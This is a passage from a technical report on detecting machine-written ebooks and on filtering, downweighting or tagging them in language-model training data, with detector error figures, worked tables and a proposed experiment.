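A detector's likelihood ratio also varies with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues found that the free Pangram detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only web pages but 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. If the detector catches 72% of machine-written pages of both kinds, a flag multiplies the odds that a page is machine-written by 16 for an English page and by about 2.5 for a bilingual one. A developer should therefore measure the ratio separately for each language and type of book.

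### Signals that overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent once you know whether a person or a machine wrote the book, and many are not. A new author usually has no earlier books, few ratings and no website. Suppose each of these is three times as likely for a machine-written book as for one by a person. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which raises a 15% chance that the book is machine-written to 83%. But if all three signals reflect only that the author is new, the true ratio is closer to 3 and the chance is closer to 35%. A developer who believed the 83% would throw out many first novels by people.

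Detectors from the same company also tend to miss the same texts. On the RAID benchmark, the free Pangram detector missed 28% of machine text and Pangram 4 missed about 13%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 3.6% of the texts. But Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the free version had missed, so both missed about 10%. Visokay and colleagues therefore left Pangram 4 out of their estimates and paired the free version with Binoculars, which works differently. Across 1.77 million old English pages, those two detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, though their misses still overlapped somewhat.

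It is probably most practical to fit a simple statistical model, such as logistic regression, to books whose authorship is known. The model estimates how much each signal adds to the others. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no machine-written examples. It measures a batch of text on vocabulary, rare phrases and how far three small language models disagree about its predictability, then calculates how unusual the batch is compared with older human text, discounting any overlap between the measures. In small tests, a simple threshold produced about four times as many false alarms as intended, and the team fixed this partly by setting the threshold on a separate sample of human text.

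### What remains after filtering

Suppose a developer has a million ebooks from 2025, half of them machine-written, and drops every book that a detector flags.

| Machine-written books missed | Human-written books wrongly flagged | Machine-written share of what passes | Human-written books lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 16.8% | 5,000 |
| 20% | 0.04% | 16.7% | 200 |
| 0.14% | 1% | 0.14% | 5,000 |
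| 0.14% | 0.04% | 0.14% | 200 |

Cutting misses almost eliminates the machine-written share, which hardly changes when false alarms fall by a factor of 25. False alarms determine how many human-written books the developer loses, which is at most 1% here.

Real miss rates can be far higher than the 0.14% from Pangram's own evaluation. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. But the share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download. If a detector missed 80% of the machine-written ebooks, they would still make up 44% of the ebooks that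 passed.

Machine-written books should be easier to detect than these rewritten abstracts, which were short and kept the content of a human original. The variation in detection between models is still worrying, because a chatbot that the detector can't recognise may have written a whole book.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97.4%. Detectors trained on newer models can also fail on older ones. Those trained on one of the three latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's abstracts. A collection of books from 2023 to 2026 probably contains text from both old and new models, so a detector needs training examples from both.

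When the researchers ran 23 specialised detectors side by side, one for each model, they caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. If Muse-Glimmer had written all the machine-written ebooks in the example and these rates held for books, using the 23 detectors would remove about 59,500 human-written books, and 1.6% of the remaining books would be machine-written. Using the single detector would remove 4,000 human-written books, and 25% of the remaining books would be machine-written.

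A developer can get an early warning of such failures by comparing word frequencies. The more the vocabulary of two models differed, the worse a detector trained on one model's text did on the other's, with a rank correlation of −0.85. When a new chatbot comes out, the developer can generate sample text, compare its vocabulary with that of earlier models, and retest the detector first on the models that differ most.

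### Dropping a book or holding it for review

The right threshold for dropping a book depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a human-written book is as bad as admitting four machine-written ones, the developer should drop only books with more than an 80% chance of being machine-written. The threshold can be lower for contemporary romance, which is plentiful, than for the history of a small town. These weightings are guesses for now, since nobody has measured how much harm a machine-written book does. In Myakala and colleagues' small training test, machine text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but removing more text than was machine-written risked making the model worse.

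Holding a book back works well when the signals are uncertain. Hoopla pulls suspect titles and holds them for review before they reach a library's live collection. A corpus builder can wait longer than a library can, because a book left out of one model's training data can go into the next model's. By then, a better detector may be able to classify it without human review. Waiting is especially useful for books published soon after a major new chatbot appears, when detectors may not yet recognise its text. The drawback is that the model misses the newest books.

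### Sampling a book less often

A developer can also set each book's sampling rate according to how likely it is to be machine-written. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, give text *i* this weight:

wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ᵇ ÷ Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ)ᵇ

Here *q* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the text is machine-written, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. A higher *b* downweights suspicious text more. For books, *q* could be the combined probability from Bayes' rule. The table shows the weights before dividing by the sum.

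| Chance that the book is machine-written | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |

The formula works only if the detector's probabilities are realistic. Drayson and colleagues found that their detector was overconfident and biased towards calling text machine-written, so they adjusted its scores and used *b* to correct the remaining bias. They also limited each text to ten appearances, so that the model would not train too often on a few texts that the detector scored as very likely human.

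They tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which they trained over successive generations on a mix of Wikipedia text and the models' own output. Weighted sampling prevented model collapse, and the final models' perplexity on human text was 1.5% to 26% lower than that of models trained on everything. When half the text was human, weighted sampling also beat a perfect filter that removed all the machine text. Some of that advantage may come from extra training, because the weighted method drew one and a half times as many samples as there were texts, while the filter kept only the human half. The team only fine-tuned existing models, the larger with 360 million parameters, so the result may not hold for pretraining a large model.

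### Keeping a book with a tag

A tag is a label in the training data that marks what kind of text follows. For example, a developer could put "machine-written score: 83" before each part of a suspected book. The model could then learn facts from the book but associate the book's style with the tag, and write less in that style when the tag is absent. No published experiment has tested this on machine-written books, but several have tested similar tags.

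Translation researchers were the first to try tagging machine-generated text. *Multi-Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation Through Multidimensional Tagging* (2021) describes adding a special token to machine-translated training sentences. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) reports that tags improved English–German translation by 1.88 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. On Vietnamese–English, the tagged model did slightly better than one untagged model and slightly worse than another.

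More recent work adds tags during pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model did as well after 160 billion tokens as a standard model trained without the tags did after 240 billion. The tags also gave some control over the output. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it followed that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

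Gao and colleagues removed the tags for the last 10% of training because a model trained only on tagged text did worse without tags. It scored 28.8% on one set of science questions, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model. If a developer tags machine-written books but includes suspected ones without their tags in this final stage, the model may learn to write like them by default. It would be safer to use only trusted human text there, such as books from before December 2022.

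The form of the tag seems to matter. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, but found that full web addresses sped up training, while topic labels and rough quality scores did not. Topic labels did help steer the output. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested finer quality scores. A three-level score had no benefit, but one at least ten times finer let a model trained on 40% less text match an ordinary one. A graded machine-writing score may therefore work better than a yes-or-no tag. The average benchmark gains in both studies were only about one percentage point or less, and combining two helpful tags gave no further lasting gain.

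Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with tags did worse when prompts were short, because they were less able to infer the type of text from a few words. Still, tagging is practical at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose training text was tagged by content type (such as book or web page), language, subject and source. Developers could add a machine-writing score as another tag.

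The closest precedents are tags that mark unwanted text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) keeps unsafe text in the corpus but inserts a warning token throughout it. When the trained model generates text, the software steers it away from wording likely to lead to that token. In principle, a developer could use the same method to steer a model away from chatbot prose.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) show in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* that behaviour tied to a marked context can still appear outside it. They taught a 120-billion-parameter model that bad behaviour belonged only in a context marked by a special token, then trained it on harmful advice in that context. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the first step. The effect was not reliable in smaller and larger models,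 and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour. A tag on machine-written novels might therefore weaken their influence on ordinary output without removing it.

Tagging also depends on detection. In the example with the weaker detector, 17% of the books tagged as human-written would be machine-written.

Hoopla lets each library decide what to do with tagged titles. Publishers of shared training corpora could give developers the same choice by including a score for each document instead of deleting any. A developer training a model to write fiction could then drop high-scoring novels, while one studying chatbot prose could keep them.

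### Who bears the errors

The errors are likely to affect self-published authors more than others, as they do when Hoopla screens books, because many signals of machine writing also indicate that a book has no publisher. A developer can reduce this problem by using those signals only to choose which books to test, and by requiring evidence from the text before dropping a book.

Non-native writers have faced a similar problem with detectors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which one of seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of English exam essays by Chinese students. The detectors rarely flagged native speakers' texts. Newer detectors do much better, but in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels counted as AI. This is another reason to count only fully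 generated passages when deciding whether to drop a book.

Missed machine-written books and false alarms can both be problems in small languages. Visokay and colleagues had to use one threshold for all non-English text, partly because 55.5% of their non-English pages were in languages missing from every test set they had. At the free detector's 36% catch rate, filtering a non-English collection that is half machine-written would only reduce that share to about 39%. False alarms also matter more in a language with only a few hundred new books a year, since there may be no similar book to replace one that the filter drops.

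Miss rates also vary by subject. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, Pangram missed 45.2% of the rewritten health abstracts and 26.5% of the rewritten social science abstracts. If books follow the same pattern, filtering will leave more machine text in medical guides, where false statements could do the most damage.

A developer can make the errors fairer by setting a separate threshold for each language and genre, using books from before 2022 to give every group about the same false-positive rate. However, the filter will miss more machine-written books in groups with stricter thresholds.

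Leaving a book out of a training set probably does its author little harm, but publicly accusing the author of using AI can do a lot. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the case was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote about it. Anyone who releases scores for named books should therefore describe the scores as estimates and give authors a way to challenge them.

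### How publishers may adapt

Most self-published authors want to get past the filters of stores and library vendors, though they have little reason to care about training filters. As they adapt, a training filter that uses the same signals will become less accurate. Easily changed signals, such as a label or a description, will probably lose their value soonest. An author's record from before 2023, or purchases by several independent libraries, should stay useful for longer. Regular checks on random samples of books would show when a signal's likelihood ratio needs updating.

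### An experiment to test the scheme

An experiment could test whether any of this improves a model. It would start with books published before December 2022, so that researchers knew people had written them. Several chatbots would then write books of the same length, genre and subject. The researchers would train matched models on web text from before 2023 and one of five sets of books:

| Version | Books in the training mix |
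|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Half human-written and half machine-written |
| Perfect filter | Human-written books only |
| Detector filter | The unfiltered set, with flagged books replaced by human-written ones |
| Downweighted | The unfiltered set, sampled with the weight formula |
| Tagged | The unfiltered set, with a machine-writing score before each passage |

The models must differ only in the books they are trained on. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a good way to do this. Its normal, filtered and annotated runs use the same number of text windows in the same order, and only the text in them differs. Replacement books should match the dropped ones in genre, so that the filtered model is not also trained on fewer travel guides, for example.

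It would be reasonable to train models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, a tenth of them from books. Each version should be trained three times to measure how much the results vary by chance, because the effects may be small. The 15 runs would take very roughly 11,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about $32,000 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of generating the books.

The researchers would compare the models in three areas:

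- **Ability:** standard benchmarks, factual questions on the books' subjects, and how well each model predicts human-written novels and guides that it has not seen.
- **Variety:** a thousand stories from each model, compared for repeated phrases, plot structure and types of ending. Readers should also rate their quality, because nonsense can look varied. In one of Drayson and colleagues' tests, GPT-2's diversity score rose from 95 to nearly 100 over nine generations while its text became far less like human writing.
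- **Values:** the 4,174 questions about AI behaviour that Tice and colleagues used, along with open questions such as "What are your goals?", which O'Brien and colleagues asked 300 times. The researchers should also examine how the stories treat conflict, anger and wrongdoing.

They should repeat all these tests after giving every model the same post-training, since a difference that disappears at that stage matters less to users.

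If the perfect filter does no better than the unfiltered mix on any measure, no detector is worth using at that dose. If the perfect filter helps but the detector filter does not, the books the detector missed are probably the reason. If tagging preserves as much variety as the perfect filter, a developer could keep the machine-written books and whatever useful facts they contain.

The team should then repeat the most informative comparisons with other shares of machine-written books and a larger model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports that the best share of machine text depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, so a result from one small model may not hold for a larger one. Another run should use real ebooks from 2025, because books made for an experiment may be more alike than books that hundreds of people prompted, edited and sold.
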